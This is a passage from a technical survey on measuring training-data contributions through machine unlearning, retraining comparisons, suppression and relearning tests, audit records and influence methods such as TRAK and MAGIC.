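Mavrothalassitis and colleagues used KLoM to test gradient ascent, with and without descent on the retain set, on ResNet-9 models trained on CIFAR-10. Most runs either left the model almost unchanged or broke it. When the forget set consisted of highly influential images, no run showed any sign of unlearning. For another set of related images, some runs worked, but removing 0.2% of the data took about a quarter of the compute needed for retraining.

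When the model had to forget only ten random images, some runs of plain gradient ascent seemed to succeed. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues call this an illusion, because an auditor could identify those runs only by comparing them with retrained models. If you try enough learning rates and stopping points, one of the runs will come close to a retrained model by chance.

Testing only the phrasings used in training can also miss facts that a model still retains. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught invented facts to nine small language models from five families, then compared 820 unlearned models with references retrained on the same stream of text without the facts to be forgotten. Unlearned models that matched the reference on the trained phrasings still gave paraphrases of the facts a loss 2.82 lower than if they had never learned them, which makes the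 facts about 17 times as probable.

Yang and Yeung also tested the retrained references against fixed limits on damage and leftover knowledge, and only one of 45 passed. Because the references are correct by construction, their failures showed that the limits were too strict for models trained on this task. Testing only unlearned models would not have revealed this.

A test can also miss a removal that happened. In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained 502 models on two datasets, retraining without one example at a time. A membership test failed to detect many of the removals. For 7.8% of the examples, the removal became detectable only when they added internal activations that the model's final layer doesn't use. This matters more for privacy than for measuring contributions, because these activations can't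 change a score computed from the outputs. But it means that failing to find a difference is weak evidence that two models match.

Luo and colleagues prove that a linear test needs at least n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²) independent features to recognise each of n removals while reacting to any other removal at most ρ times as strongly. With n = 10,000 and ρ = 0.1, the minimum is about 99. They also show that removing part of a group can look like removing all of it if the tester compares the result only with removals of unrelated examples. Anyone measuring a group's contribution should therefore also compare against partial removals.

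One test uses a task with a known right answer. A model learns a set of coloured shapes in which each colour occurs once with each shape. It then has to forget one combination, such as the red circle, while keeping the others equally probable. Of the 20 methods tested, only retraining from scratch succeeded for every combination.

### Datamodel Matching

Georgiev and colleagues solve the missing-targets problem by predicting the targets. They first tested how well unlearning would work if the targets were known, by fine-tuning the full model to reproduce a real retrained model's outputs on the forget set and a small sample of the retain set. This took less than 5% of the compute needed for retraining, and the fine-tuned model closely matched retrained models even on photographs outside the sample. A model trained from scratch needed more than 60% of a full training run to match them equally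 well on the forget set. Further fine-tuning rarely overshot the targets, because the loss is lowest when the model's outputs equal them.

A test on linear regression helps explain why the forget set has to be part of the fine-tuning. The model had 400 parameters and was trained on 100 examples, five of which it had to forget. Less than 0.01% of the change needed to reach the retrained model lay in directions that the retained examples could influence, so matching the right outputs on the retain set alone made almost no progress. Combining gradient descent with gradient ascent moved the model quickly towards the retrained one and then away from it.

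Normally nobody has a retrained model's outputs, so *Datamodel Matching* replaces them with predictions:

1. Train many models on random halves of the data and record each model's output on a photograph x.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts this output from which examples were in the half. The coefficient βᵢ(x) estimates how much training on example i adds to the output on x. The fitted formula is called a *datamodel*.
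3. Predict the retrained model's output on x by subtracting the forget set's coefficients from the full model's output: h(x) = f(x) − Σ βᵢ(x), where the sum runs over the forget set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the forget set and a sample of the retain set, then fine-tune the full model until its outputs match the predictions.

In the opening example, the full model's log-odds on the photograph are 2.25. Suppose the photograph's own coefficient is 2.00 and the forget set also contains a similar photograph with a coefficient of 0.63. The target is then 2.25 − 2.63 = −0.38, which gives a loss of 0.9. Without the second coefficient, the target would be 0.25 and the loss 0.58. Georgiev and colleagues found that an example's own coefficient was enough when the forget set was random, but not when its images were related.

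They tested the method on nine forget sets from CIFAR-10 and three from Living-17, a set of animal photographs. By KLoM, it came close to full retraining and clearly beat gradient ascent, SCRUB and further training on the retain set, which often did worse overall than leaving the model alone. They also report test accuracy, using the settings that gave each method its best KLoM on the forget set:

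| CIFAR-10 forget set | Retraining | Gradient ascent | SCRUB | Datamodel Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 random images | 88.5% | 88.3% | 88.3% | 89.9% |
| 100 related images | 88.5% | 88.1% | 82.0% | 89.9% |
| 500 related images | 88.5% | 10.9% | 85.4% | 89.9% |

The apparent advantage in the last column should worry an auditor, because removing ten random images from 50,000 can't plausibly raise accuracy by 1.4 points, and retraining shows no such rise. If accuracy were the score, an auditor using Datamodel Matching would conclude that each of the three forget sets had done more harm than it did. Evidently, a method can closely match retraining on the margins of individual photographs and still have an error in the average score that is larger than the contribution being measured.

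The method also takes a lot of compute to set up. Georgiev and colleagues trained 20,000 models on half the data each, equivalent to about 10,000 full training runs, though 1,000 models gave usable results. They leave this out of the reported compute because the same datamodels can be reused for many forget sets. TRAK, an approximation to the influence function, needs about a thousandth of the compute and gave worse matches, but it still beat the older unlearning methods. So far the method works for classifiers with few classes, and extending it to language models would require further techniques to keep the computation manageable. The published version of the paper is titled *Machine Unlearning via Simulated Oracle Matching*.

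Datamodel Matching can't independently check data attribution. It fine-tunes the model to match the full model's output minus the sum of the attribution coefficients, so the difference between the two models' outputs is that sum. If an attribution method doubled every effect, the unlearned model would show the same doubled effects, and the two would still agree. Coefficients fitted to real training runs do contain evidence from retraining, but TRAK's coefficients depend on the approximation an auditor might want to check. Either way, an independent check requires models retrained without the forget set, as in Georgiev and colleagues' KLoM tests.

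### How many training runs a comparison needs

Retrained models differ from each other, and this limits how precisely anyone can check an unlearned model. Suppose accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, and removing a source changes the average by 0.05 points. With n runs on each side, the difference between the averages has a standard error of

0.3 · √(2/n).

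For a difference of 0.05 to equal two standard errors, n has to be 2 · (2 · 0.3 / 0.05)² = 288, so the auditor would need 288 full models and 288 retrained ones. Even then, the measured difference would fall below two standard errors by chance about half the time. An 80% chance of exceeding two standard errors would take about 580 runs on each side.

Pairing the runs can reduce the number needed. If each retrained model starts from the same parameters as one of the full models and is trained on examples in the same order, as far as possible, the two models' accuracies tend to rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.75 between the paired accuracies, 72 pairs would be enough instead of 288.

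An unlearned model starts from a full model's parameters, so the two are usually closely paired. Repeated unlearning runs can therefore give nearly the same estimate of the data's contribution every time. These estimates can still share a systematic error from overshooting, which can be detected only by comparing the unlearned models with retrained ones.

In some settings, changing the random seed affects a model more than removing half its training data. Vary and colleagues compared the variance between seeds with the variance between models trained on different random halves of the data. The seed variance was 3.43 times as large for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, 0.19 times as large for BERT, a language model trained on a question-answering task, and 0.39 times as large for GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Yang and Yeung found that the loss on a single paraphrased fact could differ by 0.93 between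 retrained references, a factor of 2.5 in probability. An unlearned model that differs from one reference by that much may be no worse than another retrained model.

### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers usually test attribution methods across many removals. To compute the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), they draw random subsets of the training data, often half of it each. They use the attribution method to predict how the model's output on a test example will vary across the subsets, in the simplest case by adding up the scores of the examples in each one. They then train several models on each subset, average their outputs, and compute the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs across the subsets. The LDS is the average of this correlation over many test examples.

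Noise in training makes the score too low. If λ is the ratio of noise variance to real variance and R is the number of runs per subset, the ordinary correlation shrinks by a factor of √(1 + λ/R). With λ = 3.43, a method with a true correlation of 0.60 would score 0.29 with one run per subset and 0.46 with five. An auditor who didn't know this would mistake randomness in training for error in the attribution method.

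In November 2026 Vary and colleagues showed how to correct for this noise instead of averaging it away. They estimate the noise variance from as few as two runs on each subset and subtract it from the variance of the averaged outputs before computing the correlation. This reproduced the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings. They also removed a bias in rank correlations computed from few subsets. On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets then gave as accurate a score as 96 had before.

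The LDS measures how well a method predicts the results of removing random halves of the data, but an auditor usually wants to know the effect of removing a specific set, such as one publisher's articles. Georgiev and colleagues found that as they trained more models to fit their datamodels, the LDS kept improving while the KLoM results for small forget sets levelled off. Because the LDS is a correlation, it also can't show whether the estimates are the right size.

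### Calibrating against a few real removals

To measure the error in the estimated contributions, an auditor has to retrain the model without some of the groups in question. *Not Every Subject Should Stay* (2026), which removes individual people's video clips from a model that recognises engagement, points out that retraining shows both whether the removed data were harmful and whether unlearning reproduces the effect of removing them. Finding that an unlearned model performs better than the full one is not enough to establish either.

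A calibration could go as follows:

1. Fix the score, the unlearning settings and the number of steps in retraining. If tuning requires retrained models, use different groups for it.
2. Draw several groups at random from those to be valued. Random examples won't do as a substitute for real groups, since Georgiev and colleagues' results show that related images can be much harder to unlearn.
3. Retrain without each group, using enough seeds to make the noise small compared with the contributions.
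4. Unlearn the same groups and record the errors.
5. State the error before looking at the estimates for the remaining groups.

Here are invented results for five groups. The score is the rise in test loss, in thousandths.

| Group | Contribution by retraining | Contribution by unlearning | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 16 | +6 |
| B | 4 | 7 | +3 |
| C | 20 | 29 | +9 |
| D | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| E | 8 | 12 | +4 |

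Unlearning puts the five groups in the right order, so a correlation would make it look perfect. But its estimates are all too high, by 5 on average, and the errors have a standard deviation of about 2.5. If errors for the remaining groups are similar and roughly normal, the auditor can subtract 5 from each new estimate, with a 95% margin of about 8 either way. The margin is wide because five groups give only a rough idea of how much the errors vary.

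A new group with an estimate of 30 would then have a contribution of 25, give or take 8, which is clearly positive. A group with an estimate of 12 would have a contribution of 7, give or take 8, so the auditor couldn't tell whether it helped. If a payment or a decision to drop a supplier depended on the second group, the auditor would have to retrain the model without that group.

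## When a language model hides an effect without losing it

A language model can stop producing a fact that its parameters still hold. Suppose a model's tendency to give an author's name is the product of two parameters: a, which links the author to the name, and b, which controls whether the model completes sentences such as "The author's full name is". The full model has a = 4 and b = 1, so the product is 4. A model retrained without the author has a = 0 and b = 1, so the product is 0. Unlearning can also bring the product to 0 by changing b to 0 and leaving a at 4. If both models are then trained on other authors' names, b returns to 1 in the unlearned model and the name comes back, while the retrained model stays at 0 because its a is still 0.

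Researchers call this *suppression*, as opposed to removal. It matters for measuring contributions because the score drops without the model becoming like one that never trained on the data. In the example, the drop is correct for the forgotten author, but the unlearned model can't name any other author either, so a score that covers all the authors falls far too much. A score can also fall too little, as one based on paraphrases would for Yang and Yeung's unlearned models, which still held much of the knowledge when the wording changed.

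### Training the knowledge back

Researchers test for suppression by training the unlearned model a little further and checking whether the forgotten answers return. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran this test on a version of Llama-2-7b that had learned TOFU's facts about 200 invented authors. They made it forget ten of the authors and asked for those authors' full names. Then they trained it further on harmless text, either other facts about the ten authors or questions about the full names of authors it was meant to keep.

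After unlearning with 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on other facts about the ten authors did not restore their names. Training on questions about different authors restored them within a few steps, and fully restored them in models unlearned with SCRUB. A retrained model gave none of the names after up to 47 steps on either kind of text, so the names must have survived in the unlearned models. This tests untraining, since the forget set is a known part of the training data and a retrained model exists.

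The explanation resembles the example with a and b. Answers about names share stock phrases, and unlearning raised the loss on those phrases more than on the names. When Yoon and colleagues reworded the forget questions in many ways before unlearning, no names returned after 50 steps of unlearning. The model passed the relearning test but was still far from the retrained one. Its answers about retained authors overlapped poorly with the correct ones, scoring 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 for the original wording.

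The comparison with a retrained model is essential because a model that never learned a skill may also pick it up quickly. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained some models on records of chess games but left replies to check out of the training loss, so those models read the replies without learning to predict them. When the replies returned to the loss, the models needed less than 1% of the data that a new network needed to reach the same level, or 3% to 8% counting a short warm-up. An auditor who compared these models only with a new network would have wrongly concluded that they had retained a hidden ability to predict the replies.

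Suppression was still evident when unlearned models were compared with models that had never trained on the removed data. Marosi and Antal used gradient ascent to make chess models of up to 163 million parameters unlearn replies to check, then resumed training on everything except those replies. Within 12 steps, the share of probability on legal escapes, as opposed to moves that leave the king in danger, rose to between 81% and 91%. In models that had never trained on the replies, it moved by less than three percentage points. When the replies were put back into training, these models needed 5 to 20 times as much data as models that had once had the skill and started from the same level. The removal covered all replies to check, so untraining and removing the concept have the same standard here. The advantage of having once had the skill was weaker in a language model of 300 million parameters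 that had to unlearn subject–verb agreement, where the ratio was 0.8 to 2.7.

Many published results lack this comparison. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) made the six-billion-parameter model Yi-6B forget computer code and abstracts of scientific papers. Gradient ascent with a preservation term lowered accuracy on that text from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate. One training pass over the text brought accuracy back to about 77%. This recovery alone is weak evidence that the text's effect was only hidden, because a model retrained without the text would also improve after a pass over it.

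*Erase or Hide?* (2025) applies a stricter test to the three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. It trains the unlearned model on 10% or 30% of the forgotten facts and tests it on the rest. The model's recall of those recovered substantially. A model never trained on any of the facts could give the rest only as far as it could infer them from the ones supplied. In most of the unlearned models, even harmless training brought facts back.

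### When the target is a whole concept

Tests of whether a model has forgotten a concept are harder to interpret, because they should compare it with a model trained without any text on the subject, and nobody has one for Harry Potter or for knowledge about weapons. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for such tests, found that knowledge returned more readily when the new training text overlapped more with the forgotten text. Yoon and colleagues noticed that BLUR had also used more training steps for the related texts. With equal steps, most of the difference disappeared, and for Harry Potter even meaningless filler text revived the old answers about as well as passages about him.

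The passages about Harry Potter also give his date of birth, which is the answer to one of the test questions, so a model that had never read the books could learn it from the relearning text. Filler text contains no such answers, so it is better evidence of suppression. It still isn't conclusive, because the measure counts words shared with the original model's answers, and a damaged model would score higher if it merely started writing normal sentences again.

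*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that later changes to the parameters often restored accuracy on hazardous knowledge to near its original level, although training on unrelated samples did not. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), however, a model answered none of 20 questions on one topic after unlearning. Further training on some of the facts recovered little beyond those facts, which is roughly what should happen in a model without the knowledge. With a rival method designed to resist relearning, the model's score on the forgotten facts rose to 58%.

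Suppressed knowledge can also disappear if training continues for long enough. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) examined networks that had learned an artificial grammar and then trained on a version without some of its rules. The networks soon stopped using the deleted rules, but for a while they could relearn most of them much faster than a new network could learn them. After much longer training, that advantage remained only for the top level of the grammar. Between those two stages, relearning took more and more steps only because the rules had become less probable, so slow relearning can mean that knowledge is deeply suppressed rather than removed.

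### Rounding the parameters and looking inside

Quantisation offers a test that needs no training. It stores each parameter with fewer bits, which rounds it to one of a few permitted values. If those values are 0.1 apart and unlearning has moved a parameter from 0.52 to 0.54, rounding turns both into 0.5 and erases the change. Rounding may make a retrained model less accurate, but it should not restore the forgotten facts.

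Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which low-bit quantisation revived forgotten knowledge. In their own experiments, neither quantisation nor adversarial prompts could revive models whose general abilities had collapsed, but further training could. The return of knowledge after quantisation is therefore good evidence that it was suppressed, but knowledge that doesn't return may still be in the model.

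Probes of a model's internal activity have the same weakness. In *Beyond Forgetting*, a probe that translates each layer's activity into words found no forgotten knowledge at any layer of some models, yet further training still brought knowledge back. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) proposes a more active test for models that have to forget a class:

1. Split the original model's internal activity into separate features and find those specific to the class. Switching them off lowered accuracy on the class by more than 80%, while accuracy on other classes changed by less than 1%.
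2. Restore the original values of those features inside the unlearned model.
3. Check whether the model recognises the class again. If it does, its later layers can still use the features, so unlearning only suppressed them.

An auditor can't easily apply this test to a retrained model, because two separately trained networks don't necessarily use the same features. The auditor therefore has no baseline for how much recovery to expect from a model that never trained on the class.

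Even completely removing an effect may not produce the model that retraining without the data would. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) proves, for a very simple network, that deleting an arbitrarily small amount of data can cause the retrained model to learn a feature the full model never learned. In its example, the full model relies on a simple shortcut, and without the deleted data the network has to learn a more complicated rule. If, say, the shortcut gives 90% accuracy and the rule gives 88%, the deleted data contributed two percentage points. But if unlearning erases the shortcut without teaching the rule, and accuracy falls to 50%, an auditor comparing the full and unlearned models would report a contribution of 40 points.

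### Damage that looks like contribution

Unlearning can also lower the score by harming abilities that have little to do with the forget set. In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how far this damage spreads. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and built 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They unlearned each set from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using gradient ascent, NPO or UNDIAL, a method that trains the model towards an adjusted version of its own predictions.

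The table shows their results for gradient ascent on Llama. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the average loss per token, so doubling it adds 0.69 to the loss. The accuracy figures come from multiple-choice questions about the passages.

| Passages tested | Perplexity multiplied by | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Other passages on the same topic | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
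| Other topics | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

The damage is smaller for topics further from the forget set, but it still reaches unrelated ones. Loss rose by 1.60 on the forget set and by 0.84 on unrelated topics. Removing 50 passages from the trillions of tokens used to train such a model would almost certainly leave its knowledge of other topics unchanged. But an auditor who took the results at face value would credit those passages with nearly three percentage points of general knowledge.

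The order was the same for both models and all three methods, but the amounts differed greatly. Perplexity on the forget set rose to 12.85 times its original value with gradient ascent on Qwen and to between 1.05 and 1.65 times with NPO and UNDIAL. The gradient ascent had no preservation term, which probably explains much of the difference.

Su and colleagues also used 80 features of the texts to try to predict the damage before any unlearning. They represented the meaning of each passage as a list of numbers, and averaged these lists over the forget set and over the test passages. The distance between the two averages was the strongest predictor, with a greater distance predicting less damage. Long passages and forget sets full of similar passages predicted more damage. Features that compare the two sets mattered more than features of either set alone.

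It is unclear how reliable the predictions are. For UNDIAL, the researchers report rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 between predicted and actual damage on topics the predictor had not trained on. A control experiment on Llama, described as using the same procedure, gives 0.59. In that control, distance alone predicted damage as well as all 80 features did for UNDIAL, but less well for gradient ascent (0.43 against 0.54) and NPO (0.35 against 0.56). The predictor could help an auditor decide which forget sets need the most checking, but it can't correct a measured contribution. Unlearning does the most damage when the text is close to the test questions, and such text is also the most likely to have made a real contribution.

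### Unlearning matched text as a control

An auditor can estimate the damage by unlearning text that the model never trained on. The true contribution of such text is zero, because retraining without it changes nothing. If the forget set is a publisher's medical articles, the control could be articles that the same publisher brought out after the model's training ended. They should match the forget set in number, length, topic and similarity to one another. The auditor unlearns them with the same settings until the loss on them has risen as much as it did on the forget set, and counts any drop in the score as damage.

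Suppose unlearning the real articles lowers accuracy by 3.6 points, and unlearning three control sets lowers it by 2.6, 2.9 and 3.2. The controls average 2.9, which leaves an estimated contribution of 0.7 points. Since the controls differ by up to 0.6 points, that estimate is hard to distinguish from zero.

The subtraction assumes that unlearning damages the model's performance equally on both kinds of text. This may be wrong, because the model starts with a lower loss and different gradients on text it has memorised. If no new text is available, matched passages from the retain set can be used instead, but the estimate will be too low if those passages also contributed.

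Marosi and Antal ran a related control during training. When they kept only 10% of the replies to check in the training loss, the models learned the skill later. Their loss on other positions had to fall by a further 0.40 before they reached the same level. Leaving out an equal share of randomly chosen moves caused no delay, which rules out a general shortage of training as the cause. However, this control can't measure how much harm an unlearning procedure does.

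### When an outsider relies on the developer

The developer often runs the unlearning, and someone else depends on the result. A developer who pays publishers according to their contribution pays them less if the unlearning barely changes the model's score, while a publisher would earn more from a procedure that badly damages the model. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that in deletion cases developers have a reason to do too little, because unlearning tends to make a model less accurate. It cites two companies, Everalbum and Clearview AI, that kept personal data after people had asked for its deletion.

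Publishing the unlearned model's parameters would not settle the matter. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that training on two datasets that share no examples can produce practically the same parameters. In the one-parameter model, training on 2, 4, 6 and 20 gives a parameter of 8, and so does training on 5 and 11. Someone who sees only the 8 can't tell whether the 20 was in the training data.

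Each step of training a neural network depends on the data only through the gradient of a batch. A dishonest developer could look for other examples whose gradient is nearly the same, substitute them at every step that used the forget set, and present the result as a record of training without it. The developer could then claim that the full model needs no unlearning. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a procedure. An outsider can audit only the claim that the developer used a particular algorithm designed to be audited.

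This doesn't undermine the definition of contribution, which doesn't rely on a single set of parameters. Forging a convincing record may also be difficult in practice. *Data Forging Is Harder Than You Think* argues, partly from experiments on several kinds of hardware, that the known attacks are unrealistic and easy to detect. But an inspector can detect a forgery only if they have a detailed training record.

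Later work aims to let the developer prove, without revealing the model or the data, that it followed the procedure. The developer first publishes a *commitment*, a short code that fixes the contents of a file without disclosing them. A *zero-knowledge proof* then shows that a stated computation turned one committed file into another. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes a system with separate proofs of the original training, the unlearning, and the absence of a particular item from the remaining data. It notes that such proofs take so much computation that they suit simpler models better. *zkUnlearner* (2025) also aims to stop a developer from secretly adding data or removing more than the owner requested.

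These proofs depend on an honest commitment. *ZK-APEX* (2025) assumes that a valid commitment to the original model already exists, and treats the destruction of old copies as a separate problem. A proof that an article is absent may also miss a reworded copy of it. The larger limitation for measuring contributions is that even a flawless proof that someone ran gradient ascent doesn't show whether gradient ascent gave the right answer.

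Evidence of unlearning needs particular care when the developer computes it. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) propose measuring how much less probable a text is under the unlearned model than under the original, and checking whether this gap is larger for forgotten texts than for retained ones. Where the gap is too small, they train the model further to widen it, aiming to make each token of the forgotten text about 400 times less probable on average. This extra training improves the evidence but doesn't make the model any more like a retrained one, under which the same text might be only half as probable as under the original.

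In Tiwary and colleagues' complete system, the original model still drafts every reply. The system compares the draft's probability under the two models and generates a new draft if the gap is too large. This may keep users from seeing the facts the system was meant to forget, and Tiwary and colleagues report that it brings several measures close to those of a retrained model. But the original model is still running, so good results are not evidence that the developer has removed anything.

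To check a claimed contribution, an outsider would need at least these records:

- a commitment to the training data, made before training, that identifies the supplier's items and known copies
- the training code, random seeds, order of examples and saved states, so that an inspector can repeat randomly chosen stretches of the run
- the score and unlearning settings, fixed before anyone saw the results, along with the results of every run, including discarded ones
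- access to the full model, the unlearned model and a few retrained ones, for relearning tests and for comparisons such as KLoM or U-LiRA

Each of these can fail if the developer controls what the inspector sees. Xue and colleagues warn that developers could present only the favourable tests, and that known attacks let a model keep the data and still pass some tests. An inspector should therefore wait until the developer has committed to the records before choosing which groups to leave out when retraining and which stretches of training to repeat.

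Stricter testing also leads to more false accusations. Lin and colleagues model an inspector who runs several independent tests and declares a violation if the developer fails any of them. If each test wrongly fails an honest developer 5% of the time, ten tests would accuse that developer 40% of the time. To lower that rate without missing dishonest developers, the inspector has to know how widely the results of real retrained models vary. Usually only the developer has the data and computers to train those models.

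## Choosing between unlearning, influence scores and retraining

An auditor who has the training data can also estimate contributions without unlearning. *Influence scores*, calculated from gradients, estimate how much each training example affected an output or a test result. The auditor adds up the scores of a publisher's articles to estimate what the publisher contributed.

### TRAK, Source, TrackStar and MAGIC

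In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) avoid inverting a network's full Hessian by treating the network as a much smaller logistic regression. Near the trained parameters, a network's output changes almost linearly as the parameters move, and the gradient gives the slopes. TRAK therefore uses each example's gradient as its inputs, after multiplying it by a random matrix that shortens it while roughly preserving dot products. It builds on the Newton step for leaving one example out of a logistic regression:

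score of example i = φᵀ M⁻¹ φᵢ · (1 − pᵢ) / (1 − hᵢ)

Here φ is the shortened gradient for the output in question, and φᵢ is the shortened gradient for training example i. M is the small regression's curvature matrix, pᵢ is the probability the model gives to example i's correct label, and hᵢ is that example's leverage. With a handful of trained models, TRAK predicted the outputs of retrained models about as well as datamodels did, using 100 to 1,000 times less compute.

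TRAK looks only at finished models. *Unrolling* instead follows an example's effect through the training run, so it doesn't assume that training has converged. Suppose a one-parameter model has curvature h and learning rate η. Removing an example with gradient g from one step shifts the parameter by ηg, and every later step multiplies that shift by 1 − ηh. If the example appears in all K steps with the same gradient, the shifts add up to

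g · (1 − (1 − ηh)ᴷ) / h.

For very large K, this is approximately g/h, which is the influence function. With ηh = 0.01 and K = 50, it is about 40% of g/h, so the influence function would overstate the effect by a factor of about 2.5.

Exact unrolling needs the gradients and curvature at every training step. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) introduces Source, a method that divides the training run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each. Source helps most when a network has not converged or has gone through several stages of training.

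*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) introduces TrackStar, which computes gradient scores for models of up to 8 billion parameters trained on 365 million passages (160 billion tokens). TrackStar stores a shortened gradient for every passage in an index and compares each query with the whole index, whereas earlier methods often used a keyword search first to narrow the candidates. Compute grows in proportion to the size of the model and the data.

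*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the influence function for a neural network exactly. It gives every training example a weight of 1 and calculates how fast the final score would change if an example's weight fell. It works backwards from the last training step to the first. At each step, it tracks how sensitive the final score is to the model's state and how the examples in that batch changed the state. To save memory, it stores only a few states and recomputes the others.

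Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the training data, retrained, and compared the results with MAGIC's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a small language model. The best older method reached 0.25 on the image classifier and did no better than guessing on Gemma. MAGIC also predicted the size of the effects correctly.

This comparison disadvantages the older methods, because they predict an average over seeds. MAGIC predicts how one model would have differed under the same seed, so its test contains no noise from training. The auditor would have to repeat the calculation for several seeds to estimate a contribution as an average over seeds. Giving an example a weight of zero also leaves a gap in its batch. For a large source, MAGIC therefore estimates the effect of training for the same number of steps on less text,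 not the effect of filling the gaps with text from other sources.

The calculation takes three to five times as much compute as training, and must be repeated for each score. An auditor needs only one calculation if the score is the average loss on a whole test set, but a thousand to get separate results for a thousand outputs. The method also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the weights, and with many standard recipes it doesn't. Starting the calculation a few hundred steps into training usually solves this, but leaves out the contribution of everything the model learned before that point.

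| Tool | Needs | To measure a new group | To use a new score | Agreement with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The retain set | A full training run per seed | Test the same models again | The standard |
| Unlearning a group | Full model, forget set, usually some retained data | A short training run | Test the same models again | Ranges from close to the wrong sign |
| Unlearning an output | Full model, all training data | Add up scores | A short run and a pass over the training data | Good for single pictures, poor for painting styles |
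| TRAK | A few trained models, stored gradients | Add up scores | Compare new gradients with the stored ones | Below 0.4 in MAGIC's tests, better in its own |
| Source | Saved states, all training data | Add up scores | Compare new gradients with the training gradients | Better than older methods, especially before convergence |
| TrackStar | One trained model, stored gradients | Add up scores | Compare new gradients with the stored ones | Too large to test by repeated retraining |
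| MAGIC | Full record of a smooth training run | Add up scores | Three to five training runs' worth of compute | 0.96 to 0.97 for a random 1%, lower for 20% |

Influence scores cover every example at once, so they can point to a source that nobody suspected. The auditor can also regroup the examples by author, year or website without further training, whereas unlearning requires a new run for each grouping.

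The main reason to choose unlearning is that adding up influence scores is least reliable for large removals. MAGIC calculates the initial rate of change exactly but still gets less accurate as more data is removed, so a better gradient calculation can't solve the problem. Unlearning recomputes its gradients as the model changes. It also produces a model that the auditor can test on any measure, including those without a gradient, such as how often a judge prefers the model's essays. Once the altered models exist, assessing new outputs takes little time, as with GUDA's 1.6 seconds per picture. But unlearning can also change the model a lot in the wrong direction, as gradient ascent did with the false documents in RESTOR.

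### Where simpler methods do as well

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested attribution methods on three practical tasks for language models, along with baselines such as keyword search and *representation similarity*, which compares the model's internal activity on two texts. It did not test unlearning.

The first task was choosing training data. They trained a billion-parameter model for another 200 steps on text selected by each method, then averaged its accuracy on seven benchmarks. When training resumed from step 30,000, random selection gave 49.8%, keyword search and gradient similarity both gave 50.3%, and a classifier for educational text gave 50.6%. Gradient similarity used about ten times as much compute as the classifier. When they selected data for fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, both gradient methods did worse than the average random selection on all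 three benchmarks.

Another task was finding fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. On a measure where 1 is perfect, representation similarity scored 0.99 with the largest model, while no gradient method scored above 0.63. Jiao and colleagues then added examples in which an assistant safely refuses a harmful request. Representation similarity fell to 0.59 and the best gradient method to 0.44, because both methods wrongly flagged these refusals as unsafe. Wildguard, a text classifier, stayed at about 0.82.

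Attribution did better at tracing facts. Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the training passages, for instance Microsoft with Google, so that matching words would no longer reveal the source. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient similarity ranked 58% of the relevant passages in its top 50, compared with 24% for keyword search. With the 8-billion-parameter model, representation similarity tied with the best gradient method at 63%, although the paper concludes that attribution consistently beats the baselines on this task.

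Most of these tests measure whether a method finds useful or relevant text, not whether it predicts the effect of removing that text. Wildguard can detect a toxic passage but not whether the passage changed the model. An auditor should still run a simple baseline alongside any influence scores, because if both produce the same shortlist, the extra compute brought no benefit.

### Tracing social reasoning to its training data

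Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used influence scores to find the text behind an ability, then unlearned some of it as a check. Their paper, *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, was accepted at COLM, a conference on language models, under the title *Capability Provenance in Language Models*. They used OLMo3-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, whose developer, the research institute Ai2, also publishes the training data, about 1.26 billion unique documents.

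The researchers sorted most of the documents into 24 topics and 24 formats, which makes 576 categories. They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each, 5.68 million in all, and scored them with TrackStar against four sets of multiple-choice questions:

- SocialIQA, on reasoning about everyday social situations
- ARC-Challenge, on reasoning about school science
- the social science questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test
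- the science and technology (STEM) questions from MMLU

They took the documents' gradients from the base model and the questions' gradients from its instruction-tuned version, which follows the question format more reliably.

Across the 576 categories, average scores for SocialIQA, the social reasoning benchmark, had correlations of only 0.06 to 0.22 with those for the other three benchmarks, which had correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with one another. Performance on SocialIQA drew on literature, social life and question-and-answer pages, while performance on the others drew more on technical documentation. The top category for SocialIQA, customer-support pages about literature, scored 16 standard deviations above the mean for that benchmark but below average for the other three. This result is odd enough to need a check that doesn't depend on the scores alone.

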